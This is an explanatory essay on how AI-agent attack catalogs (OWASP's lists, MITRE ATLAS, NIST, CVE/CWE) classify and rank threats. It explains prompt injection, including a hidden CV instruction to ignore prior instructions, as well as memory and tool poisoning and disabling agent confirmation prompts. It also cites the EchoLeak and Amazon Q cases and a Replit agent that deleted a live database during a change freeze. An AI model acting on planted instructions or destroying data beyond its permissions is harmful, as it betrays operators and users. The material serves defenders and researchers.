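# How catalogs of attacks on AI agents are built, and why they disagree

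## Agents, attacks and the catalogs that list them

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps and with memory. A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. The tools turn its output into actions such as searching a mailbox, running a command or paying an invoice, so anyone who can influence the output can influence the actions. Several organizations publish catalogs of ways to do this. A catalog is a maintained list of attacks, weaknesses, vulnerabilities or risks, with a name or identifier for each entry.

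People who build, test and defend agents need these lists so that they can use the same terms. The software consultancy Thoughtworks, in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. But several vocabularies exist. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents Cisco's own framework, describes the available guidance as fragmented and each framework as a partial solution, with gaps in the coverage of agents. Other publishers have since added a good deal on agents, so the criticism about coverage is less accurate now, but the guidance is still fragmented. Catalogs differ in their taxonomy (the rule for dividing a subject into classes) and their admission rule (the evidence or procedure a publisher requires before listing a new class). They also change at very different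 speeds.

### How an agent works, and how text can hijack it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. At each step, the scaffolding, which is ordinary program code, assembles a single text from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, notes from memory and any outside content, such as a web page. The model continues that text with either an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Larger systems contain several sub-agents, and some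 run with little or no human oversight.

A model receives instructions and data through one channel. When an operator asks it to summarize an email, the email arrives in the same stream of text as the operator's instructions. This allows prompt injection, where text causes a model to follow instructions its operator did not intend. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre defines the direct form as an attacker typing the instructions into the chat or input field. In the indirect form, the attacker places the instructions in content that the model reads, and needs no access to the system.

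A recruiting tool gives a simple example of the indirect form. The operator instructs a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and written by David C, a technical director there.

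The comparison in that title matters for what follows because most security specialists think of SQL injection when they first meet prompt injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed between two quotation marks in a query. If the visitor types a quotation mark and then a database command, the quotation mark ends the data early and the database runs the command. The standard fix is the parameterized query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then cannot treat the text as a command, whatever it contains.

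Language models have no equivalent fix. David C argues that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), without distinguishing data from instructions. Developers can train models to give priority to certain instructions, mark outside content as data, or screen for suspicious phrases, but each method imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Screening for known phrases is especially weak because attackers can reword an attack endlessly. David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, and therefore recommends limiting the damage through ordinary code outside the model. One rule cited in the article is that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges, so an agent that reads email from strangers should have no access to powerful tools.

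The argument matters more for agents than for chatbots. A hijacked chatbot produces a bad answer, but a hijacked agent can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the same tools.

Attackers can also leave hostile text in an agent's memory or tools for the model to read later. Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in what an agent stores and reads again. For instance, a single email could lead an agent to save a note that a certain bank account belongs to a trusted supplier. The note could misdirect a payment weeks later, when the email is no longer in the text the model sees. Tool poisoning means placing hostile instructions in the description or output of a tool that an agent uses. The scaffolding gives tool descriptions to the model to help it choose among tools, so a poisoned description can affect the model's behavior even if the agent never runs that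 tool.

### Vulnerability, weakness, technique, risk category, incident

Security catalogs count different things, as one case of SQL injection shows. Many organizations exchanged files through Progress Software's MOVEit Transfer. Its web application had an SQL injection flaw, and in May 2023 a criminal group known as Cl0p began using the flaw to steal files from the product's customers.

The flaw itself was a vulnerability, which is a specific flaw in one product. Each entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) covers one vulnerability, and this one has the identifier CVE-2023-34362. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organization that may assign these identifiers within an agreed scope.

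The mistake behind the flaw was a weakness, a type of mistake that can produce vulnerabilities in many products. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogs weaknesses and lists SQL injection as CWE-89. Thousands of unrelated products have had SQL injection vulnerabilities.

Cl0p used a technique, which is a way for an attacker to reach a goal. ATT&CK, the US nonprofit MITRE's catalog of attacks on conventional systems, has an entry for exploiting an application that faces the public internet. That entry fits the MOVEit attack and would still fit if the flaw had been of another type.

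"Injection" is a risk category, a broad kind of harm or failure that a publisher ranks by importance. It is on the Top 10 list for web applications from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, and covers SQL injection and several related mistakes. Each theft from a MOVEit customer was an incident, an event with a date and a victim.

People use these units for different tasks. A customer of Progress Software needed the CVE identifier to find out whether its copy of the product required the patch. A programmer who wants to avoid the mistake in new code needs to know the weakness, and an analyst watching a network for intruders needs to know the technique. A manager deciding what to pay for first may need only the risk category.

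The units do not convert cleanly into one another either. MITRE maintains a view, or selection of CWE entries, that sorts weaknesses under the categories of OWASP's web list. In *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, MITRE forbids using that view's identifier to label a real vulnerability. A whole top-ten list is too broad to describe what went wrong in one product.

Prompt injection does not fit this scheme well. OWASP ranks it first among the risks to applications built on language models. David C calls it a class of application vulnerability, then proposes treating it as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an attacker without those privileges tricks into acting for them, and CWE has long had an entry for it. The usual confused deputy can be fixed, but according to David C, the language model can't be. A catalog that lists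 fixable flaws in products will have trouble with an attack that exploits how a model normally works.

### The main catalogs

Eight catalogs matter most for agents, and OWASP publishes two of them. Its list for applications built on language models first appeared in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP (2026) posted the newest edition on August 3, 2026. It has the same ten categories as the previous edition, but eight of them are in new positions. OWASP (2025) issued a separate list for agents in December 2025.

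ATLAS is MITRE's catalog of techniques against AI systems. When its website launched in June 2021, MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques, grouped under 16 tactics, the attacker's broader aims. MITRE had imported 14 of those tactics from ATT&CK. The release of May 27, 2026 listed 101 techniques, still under 16 tactics (MITRE, 2026). Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit one joint project with companies for more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and they report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. ATLAS overlaps with ATT&CK, whose October updates also include AI-focused techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

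NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning began as a draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). The current final edition is AI 100-2 E2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to an OECD summary, it covers direct and indirect prompt injection and the security of agents. It also covers older attacks on systems that classify or predict. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. Comments close on December 18. In the draft, NIST uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

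CWE is the largest of the catalogs published in numbered editions. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that version 5.0 has 1,477 entries, 956 of which are weaknesses, and that it lets editors link an entry to phases of an AI system's life cycle. CVE has no editions because new records appear continuously.

Of the remaining two, one is by Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, and the other is by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. A dash in the table means that no publisher's page confirmed which edition is newest.

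| Catalog | Publisher | Unit listed | Intended reader | First edition | Newest edition, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | Risk category | Developers, architects, security teams and their chiefs | 2023 | 2026 edition, August 3, 2026 |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Risk category | Builders, defenders and decision-makers | December 9, 2025 | The first edition, titled "for 2026" |
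| ATLAS | MITRE | Technique | Defenders of AI systems | June 2021 | Monthly releases; version 2026.05 dates from May 27, 2026 |
| AI 100-2 | NIST | Class of attack, by life cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems | Draft, March 2023 | Final: E2025, March 2025. Draft successor: SP 2400-102, November 9, 2026 |
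| Taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems | Microsoft | Failure mode (a way in which an agent can go wrong) | Security professionals and machine learning engineers | April 2025 | – |
| MAESTRO | CSA | Threat, by layer of the agent's architecture | Security engineers, researchers and developers | February 2025 | – |
| CVE | CVE Program | Vulnerability | Vendors, and the teams that find and patch flaws | 1999 | Continuous; no editions |
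| CWE | MITRE | Weakness | Developers, analysts and makers of security tools | 2006 | Version 5.0, October 28, 2026 |

Publishers try to reconcile their catalogs with crosswalks, which are tables that match the entries of one catalog to those of another. OWASP (2026) said that it had expanded the mappings in the new edition of its LLM list to NIST's taxonomy, ATLAS, CWE and its own list for agents. A crosswalk helps a team that has to report in two vocabularies. However, it cannot turn a risk category into a technique, and someone still has to choose when a single entry in one catalog corresponds to six in another.

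The differences in the table come from four views of what a catalog is for. OWASP's contributors rank risks by expert consensus, so that a team with limited time knows where to begin. MITRE's ATLAS records what attackers do and links techniques to case studies. Microsoft and the CSA derive threats from a model of the system, asking what could fail in each part of an agent, whether or not anyone has attacked it yet. NIST uses some of the same method, starting its taxonomy from a scheme, but drew heavily on the research literature to fill it in. The fourth view is that the software industry already has a working system for naming flaws, in CVE and CWE, and should extend it to agents before building another.

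## Ranking risks by expert consensus, as OWASP does

A short ranked list is useful to a team that is about to release an application. The team may have a few days for security work, and most of its members are not security specialists. Ten risks in order of importance help them decide what to do first, which a catalog with hundreds of entries doesn't, and are few enough to keep in mind during a design review. OWASP has used this format for web applications since 2003, so many developers already know how to read it.

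The case for letting practitioners choose the order is strongest when a technology is new. Steve Wilson, who founded the list for language model applications, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the list first appeared in 2023. If OWASP had waited for a record of attacks, it would have published nothing during the years when companies were making their basic design choices. Practitioners can also draw on knowledge that isn't in public records. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their systems, learns which attacks work against dozens of clients but usually cannot publish the details. When practitioners vote, they can use that knowledge and also consider an attack that researchers demonstrated last week and that has no victims yet.

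Experts can also be wrong together. Wilson recalls that the community first thought prompt injection was like SQL injection, a problem that careful developers could largely avoid. He now says this was false and that prompt injection is as unavoidable as death and taxes. The early contributors ranked the risk first but misjudged whether anyone could fix it.

### Who proposes, writes and ranks the entries

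OWASP published the first edition, version 1.0, in August 2023, and later editions followed a similar process. OWASP described a team of nearly 500 experts, of whom more than 125 contributed actively. Over about a month, team members wrote up 43 possible threats, and several rounds of voting cut these to ten. A sub-team then worked on each entry and submitted it to public review. The wider OWASP GenAI Security Project now has more than 600 contributors in 18 countries, according to IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack* (2026). OWASP's figure of 30,000 members counts people who follow the project on LinkedIn.

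Far fewer people seem to have set the order in 2026. OWASP credits that edition to hundreds of experts. But according to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), the expert side of the ranking was a survey of roughly 29 practitioners. RockCyber is in a position to know, because it is the consultancy of Rock Lambros, whom Cyber Security News names as the list's project lead alongside Wilson. Both figures can be right if hundreds of people drafted and reviewed entries while about 29 answered the survey.

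A survey of that size can separate the top of a list from the bottom, but not neighboring entries. Suppose 29 people rank the candidates, and their answers for any one entry have a standard deviation of three places. The standard error is then 3/√29, or about 0.56 places, for an entry's average rank and about 0.8 places for the difference between two such averages. Two entries less than a place and a half apart could easily change order if a different 29 people answered.

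Many contributors work for companies that sell protection against the risks on the list. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security vendor. In September 2026, OWASP announced F5 and WitnessAI as Gold sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as Silver sponsors. The same release included endorsements from executives at several security companies and promoted an expanded OWASP directory of AI security products. Vendors have a legitimate place in this work because they see attacks on many customers at once and employ a large share of the people who study such attacks.

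Still, their commercial interest is clear. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, which sells security for agents, welcomed the rise of "excessive agency" to third place because it shows enterprises where to start. There is no public sign that any sponsor has influenced a rank. Self-selection is a more likely source of bias, since people who have chosen to work on one kind of attack will tend to sincerely rate it as a high risk.

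### The 2026 edition

For the 2026 edition, the project leaders checked the vote against records for the first time. They collected 7,714 records from four public sources, which RockCyber names. Three are databases of software flaws: CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV, which covers open-source packages. The fourth, AIAAIC, collects reports of harm from AI and other automated systems. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers, programs that read each record and assigned it to a category. The classifiers could sort 6,639 of the records, and the rest had too little detail.

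The vote counted for about 75% of the final ranking and the records for about 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders favored the vote because the list is a consensus product and because one unusual year of data could otherwise override the judgment of practitioners.

| Risk category | What it covers | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text, images or audio that make a model follow instructions its operator did not intend | 1 | 1 |
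| Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets or credentials | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or independence than the task needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Compromised models, software packages or datasets from outside | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with the data that shapes a model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up huge costs or exhaust the service | 10 | 6 |
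| Misinformation | False output that a person or program acts on | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure ("system prompt leakage" in 2025) | Leaks of operator instructions, tool descriptions and other text the user should not see | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the searchable stores from which a model retrieves documents | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Passing a model's output to other software without checking it | 5 | 10 |

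The growth of agents explains much of the change in the rankings. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) links the rise of excessive agency to real deployments, where a model may hold all the privileges of the user who deployed it. Agents also contribute to unbounded consumption, which rose four places, more than any other entry. One request to an agent can set off many model calls, searches and retries, so an attacker can impose a large bill at almost no cost. Limiting the number of requests does little to prevent this, and OWASP now recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents caught in loops.

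Improper output handling fell furthest, from second in 2023, when it was called "insecure output handling", to last now. OWASP nevertheless widened the entry in 2026 to cover, for example, chat programs that automatically load links in a model's output and so leak data to whoever controls the links. Advait Patel, a security engineer who spoke to ReversingLabs, attributes the fall to the growing urgency of the other nine risks. Ranks only express relative importance, so comparing two editions doesn't show whether a risk has become less serious or others have become more so.

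Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubts the new ranking of excessive agency. He argues that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so limiting it could leave an organization less secure. He is objecting more to the remedy of limiting agency than to the risk itself, since an agent with broad permissions can still do a lot of damage before it fixes any security gaps.

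The list still has ten entries, but the document behind it has grown from 46 pages to 122, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). This slightly weakens the argument from limited attention, because a busy developer can still read the ten headings in a minute but now needs much longer to read the instructions for acting on them.

### Where the votes and the records disagree

The project compared at least twelve candidate categories, ten of which made the list. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the records. They placed misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top of the records. Sensitive information disclosure ranked high on both measures.

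RockCyber summarizes the overall match with Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. The formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases in which the labels agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. RockCyber's result was 0.20. If both sides had sorted the categories into three equal tiers, for example, chance alone would put a third of the categories in the same tier, and a kappa of 0.20 would mean that about 47% matched.

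The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be nil or moderate. RockCyber concludes that there isn't enough signal to say which. The comparison covers only a dozen or so categories, so moving one or two of them changes the result a good deal.

The weights alone do not explain why prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged the ranks, with 75% of the weight on the vote and 25% on the records. Prompt injection, ranked 1 in the vote and 12 in the records, would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75. An entry ranked 2 on both measures would score 2.0 and place above it, since lower scores rank higher. Under this method, prompt injection would lose to such an entry whenever the records had more than one eleventh of the weight, or about 9%.

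OWASP must have done something else. ReversingLabs reports that, according to the project leaders, the quarter weight can shift an entry by a tier where belief and evidence are far apart, but cannot rewrite the list by itself. That description fits more than one procedure, and OWASP might, for instance, have combined scores instead of ranks. With invented numbers, if prompt injection scored 95 out of 100 in the vote and 5 in the records, its total would be 72.5, while a rival with 70 and 65 would total 68.75. Under this method, an entry stays ahead if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the records.

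OWASP might also have seen the mismatch and chosen to discount the records for this one entry. Citadelo states that expert opinion kept prompt injection first. Invicti says the main reason it stayed first was OWASP's explanation for the low count. If that is right, OWASP used the records to check the vote for every entry except the top one, and prompt injection's first place depends on whether the explanation is sound.

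### Testing the "defense effect"

OWASP calls its explanation the defense effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as writing, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." Similarly, a country with high vaccination rates records few measles cases, but would record many more if vaccination stopped.

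However, the count would also be low if prompt injection rarely did any harm. If defenses are instead holding the count down, there should have been more incidents per application before teams adopted them. The project has no good baseline for checking this, because 2026 was the first year in which it had enough data to use. Poorly defended organizations should also suffer more incidents than well-defended ones, but checking that would require records of the victims' defenses, which vulnerability databases do not include.

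A third prediction is that other risks that teams work hard to prevent should also have low counts. A rough check is already possible, and it goes against OWASP. Companies have spent heavily for decades on preventing leaks of personal data, yet sensitive information disclosure still ranks high in the records. SQL injection has had a reliable fix for many years, and CVE contains thousands of cases of it. In a database of flaws, effort may even raise the count, because the researchers who look hardest for a flaw are the ones who report it.

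The defense effect is also hard to reconcile with what OWASP's own people say about defenses. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If they are right, defenses that stop injections are unlikely to explain the low count.

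OWASP could reply that the defenses limit the damage instead. An injection succeeds, but the agent lacks the permissions to do anything serious, so nobody files a report. This fits the main advice in the 2026 list, which is to assume that the model will be fooled and to design the rest of the system to limit the harm. But excessive agency ranks high in both the vote and the records, which suggests that many deployed agents have more permissions than they need. If teams were limiting permissions well enough to hide most injections, excessive agency should be less common.

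RockCyber explains the low count differently, saying that CVE and similar databases were designed for flaws in particular products and that prompt injection fits them badly. There is often no faulty version to name, no patch to release and no vendor who agrees that anything is broken. If this explanation is right, the count would stay low however many attacks took place.

The word "incident" is misleading, because three of the four sources list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them.

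Some attacks probably go unnoticed. RockCyber points out that a model following a planted instruction gives a fluent, confident answer without errors or crashes, which monitoring software registers as healthy.

The classifiers could also have lowered the count. Suppose a hostile email tricks an agent into forwarding a customer database. The incident involves both prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information, as well as excessive agency if the agent never needed to be able to send mail. A classifier that assigns one category per record may leave out the prompt injection, because reports usually describe the damage more fully than its cause.

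OWASP's diagram of the ten risks shows how much could depend on that choice. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes it as a set of rings, with the ways into a system on the outside, the conditions that make an attack worse in the middle, and three impacts at the center. Judging by the definitions, the three impacts are leaked information, runaway costs and misinformation. Prompt injection belongs on the outside. If the classifiers tended to label records by their outcome, they would have undercounted prompt injection and overcounted the impacts.

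The classifiers could not sort 1,075 records, about 14% of the total, which leaves further room for error. If each of the 6,639 sorted records received one category, prompt injection, in twelfth place, can account for at most a twelfth of them, or 553. That is just over half the number of unsorted records. If many of the unsorted records lacked detail because nobody had worked out how the attacker got in, prompt injection's true position could be a good deal higher than twelfth.

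OWASP could test these explanations with the data it already has. It could rank the categories separately in AIAAIC, which does not require a product version or a patch. If prompt injection ranked much higher there than in the three databases of flaws, the format of those databases would be the likely cause. OWASP could also allow several categories per record and have people check a sample of the classifiers' decisions. Until someone runs these tests, the mismatch between the categories and the databases is a better-supported explanation than the defense effect. The low count is weak evidence against the vote and equally weak evidence that defenses are working.

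### Misinformation and the use of a ranking

OWASP thinks the voters missed something about misinformation. It argues that a false answer once only misled a reader, but an agent may now act on it or pass it to another program. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, wasting three hours of an engineer's time. An agent with write access to live systems could do more damage with the same mistake.

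Outside evidence supports the high count. Hernan Huwyler's *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorts 133 AI incidents from that year into nine categories, and misuse and unreliable output dominate. But such collections depend heavily on press coverage, and a chatbot's embarrassing falsehood is more newsworthy than a flaw in a document store. The voters may also have ranked misinformation low because it needs no attacker, and many security specialists would regard it as a matter for product quality teams.

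The combined ranking moved misinformation up by only two places, to seventh. RockCyber advises against budgeting by rank, and recommends spending first on the risks where the vote and the records agree, then adjusting for an organization's own exposure. Eric similarly concludes from OWASP's diagram that a team should decide which final impact it can least tolerate and work outward from there. A hospital and an online shop would use the same ten entries in different orders. Following this advice means keeping the short list but giving up much of the ranking, which makes sense because so little separates neighboring entries.

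### A separate list for agents

OWASP published its first list of threats to agents, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, in February 2025. It starts from a general model of how an agent plans, remembers and uses tools, and describes fifteen threats. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed in December 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its review board included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

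| Entry | Name | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials or rights it should not have |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other component from outside is compromised |
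| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that an attacker has supplied or shaped |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | False or hostile content stays in what the agent reads later |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from one another |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because they trust the agent |
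| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and keeps acting |

When OWASP cut its list from fifteen threats to ten, it dropped the separate entry for actions that nobody can trace afterward because the agent's logs are missing or incomplete. An investigator would need those logs after any of the failures in the Top 10. The Top 10 also has no separate entry for prompt injection, since OWASP treats it mainly as a means of hijacking an agent's goals.

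OWASP separates its two lists by the role of the model. According to Invicti, the list for language model applications covers a model used as a component of an application. The agentic list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions, and can trigger consequences elsewhere. OWASP says neither list is complete without the other.

The line between a component and an actor is hard to apply to a real product. Citadelo describes a tool that summarizes email and also has permission to send it. The model is a component in an ordinary application, and the unneeded permission is a case of excessive agency, which is third on the first list. If the developer lets the tool remember past conversations and answer routine messages, the model becomes an actor, and the same permission also falls under the second list. OWASP handles such cases with cross-references from excessive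 agency and unbounded consumption to the agentic list. A team whose software update turns the model into an actor will have to notice that the second list now applies.

The agentic list has no equivalent of the 7,714 records, so its order depends on expert judgment, much as the first list's did in 2023. OWASP does cite individual cases in support of its entries, but a rule that admitted only cases with both an attacker and a victim would exclude three of the best known. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a company's data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking anything. Researchers found it, and Microsoft fixed it and reported that no customers were affected. In July 2025 an attacker slipped instructions to delete files and cloud resources into Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, but Amazon reported no damage to customers. The same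 month, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, with no attacker involved.

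## Recording what attackers do, as MITRE ATLAS does

ATLAS entries describe what an attacker does, and an action often leaves a trace that a defender can look for. For example, the entry Modify AI Agent Configuration covers changing an agent's settings so that it no longer asks its user before running a command. An analyst who monitors a company's systems can search for a change to the settings file, but can't search the logs for a risk such as "excessive agency".

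This argument for recording behavior is especially strong for agents. If nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, defenders have to catch what follows it. After a successful injection, the attacker still has to learn which tools the agent has, reach the valuable data and send it out. Suppose an attack takes four steps and the defender has an even chance of noticing each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker goes unnoticed in only one of 16 attempts on average. In practice the chances are not fully independent, because a company that keeps no record of its agent's actions will miss all four steps. Even so, a defender who watches for several actions can miss some and still detect the attack.

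*A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes the method as reading adversaries' playbooks and then building detection rules and security controls from them. Suneel Sundar directs research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, whose member companies help develop ATLAS.

A company can also use the playbook to rehearse for attacks. Cunningham and Dotter report that the center has written its first scenarios for imitating attacks on AI systems. The scenarios inject prompts into an organization's chatbot, using automated scripts that let a team swap in different models. The center plans to connect them to Caldera, MITRE's tool for imitating attackers. A team could then repeat an attack after every update to check that its alarms still go off.

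Case studies tie the entries to particular events, so a reader who doubts an entry can look at what happened, which isn't possible with a survey of practitioners. For example, MITRE (2023) cites an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million.

### What ATLAS inherits from ATT&CK

MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK and kept its main parts. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal, and divides some techniques into more specific sub-techniques. Memory poisoning, for example, is a sub-technique of AI Agent Context Poisoning, which falls under the tactic Persistence, the goal of keeping access to a system. Another sub-technique covers poisoning a chat thread that many people may share. ATLAS also includes mitigations, which are defenses linked to techniques, and case studies, which retell an attack as a sequence of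 steps, each matched to a technique.

The July 2026 data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to an equivalent in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers any kind of access to a model, from sending it questions through a public service to knowing its internal workings. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practice on.

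Those totals match the 2021 edition, but the set has changed over time. The July file dates Command and Control, the goal of sending orders to compromised systems, to April 2024. It dates Lateral Movement, the goal of moving from one system to another, to October 2025. MITRE seems to have dropped some of the imported tactics and restored them when it needed them to describe attacks on AI systems.

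Because of this inheritance, a security team can add ATLAS to the tools and habits it already has. But ATT&CK keeps changing. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, while ATLAS still had it as a single tactic in July. A team that uses both now has to translate between the old tactic and the two new ones.

The two catalogs also include different evidence. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations". ATLAS has always included realistic demonstrations by researchers as well. Like OWASP, it could therefore cover language models before there were many attacks on them, but a good deal of it records what researchers have done and attackers might copy.

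### From submission to release

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study through the ATLAS website. According to MITRE's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *mitre-atlas/atlas-data*, the website automatically checks an uploaded case study against a schema, a formal description of the required fields. This check catches missing fields but does not verify that the attack took place. MITRE decides what to accept. Trend Micro, a security company, said when it announced its own case study that MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020.

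Victims who do not want publicity have another route. MITRE runs a separate database for sharing incidents and accepts protected or anonymous reports.

PromptRiskDB's copy of a finished ATLAS case study, *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution*, divides the attack into nine steps that use nine techniques. The record also links to a CVE entry and is labeled "Exercise", which marks the attack as a demonstration.

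If a step in a case study fits no existing technique, the case can lead to a new one. In November 2025, Microsoft described a backdoor called SesameOp. Its operators sent commands to infected computers through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface that programs use to reach OpenAI's models, so the traffic looked like ordinary use of an AI service. Zenity contributed the ATLAS case study, which led to a new technique called AI Service API.

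MITRE's scripts then combine all the entries into one file that other software can read. MITRE also publishes the data in STIX, a standard format for sharing information about threats, so a company can load each new edition into its monitoring tools.

Automatic loading causes problems when MITRE reorganizes the catalog. *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, a page in MITRE's separate catalog of defenses, gives that technique the number AML.T0104. The July file has no such number and puts the same material under AML.T0115.002. Any detection rule that uses the old number needs correcting. The July file also contains errors. Its entry on using stolen session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, links to AML.T0103 for the theft. That number belongs to Deploy AI Agent, and the technique for stealing cookies is AML.T0113. A person would notice the mistake at once, but a program following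 the link would retrieve the wrong technique.

### Three levels of evidence

Since autumn 2025, each technique has had a maturity level, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system. "Realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident. Readers can filter out the levels they don't need on the website.

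ATLAS therefore requires little evidence to include a technique, and labels each one to show how much evidence it has. Readers have to judge a technique's importance themselves, whereas OWASP gives them a single rank in which voters have already combined likelihood, severity and their own experience.

In July 2026, MITRE divided tool poisoning into three sub-techniques and gave each a different level. Poisoning a tool's description is rated demonstrated. Poisoning its program code is rated realized, and MITRE cites a tool for the email service Postmark that contained a backdoor for stealing messages. Deliberately returning hostile content when the agent calls the tool is rated only feasible. Poisoning the code goes beyond the usual meaning of tool poisoning, because the model doesn't have to read or obey malicious instructions. For example, an email tool could send the requested message and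 also blind-copy the attacker.

The parent entry counts as realized, the highest level among its three sub-techniques. A reader who filters by the parent's level could therefore conclude that attackers are using all three. Other entries with sub-techniques follow the same pattern.

Small differences in definition also affect the levels. Suppose an agent's search tool returns a page containing a hostile instruction. If the attacker planted the page in the company's document store, the technique is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which is rated feasible. If the text arrived through an email or a support ticket, it can count as Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, which is rated demonstrated. A page on the attacker's own website may be a Drive-by Compromise instead, and a malicious tool that invents the page falls under tool poisoning. The model reads the same instruction in every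 case, but each level describes the evidence for only one route, so a defender should be slow to dismiss a feasible route when a similar one has already worked.

The entries numbered from AML.T0081 to AML.T0115 include most of the recent work on agents. In the July file, 35 of these techniques and sub-techniques apply to agents. By level, 22 are demonstrated, 10 are realized and 3 are feasible. Of the ten realized entries, two are parents that repeat the level of a sub-technique, and two more, AI Service API and Deploy AI Agent, mainly describe attackers using AI for their own purposes. Two of the other six involve using an agent's tools to steal or destroy data. The other four are supply-chain attacks, such as publishing a poisoned model or turning a trusted component malicious in a later update.

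This suggests that real attackers have mostly reached agents through software that people chose to install. It could also reflect what investigators can find, since anyone can examine a malicious package in a public registry, but a successful prompt injection may leave only a normal-looking conversation.

MITRE raises a technique's level when new evidence appears. A MITRE report of February 2026 listed destroying data through an agent's tools as "demonstrated", and the July file lists it as "realized". However, one real incident is enough for the top level, so a technique that criminals tried once and abandoned would have the same label as one they use every day.

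### The expansion to agents

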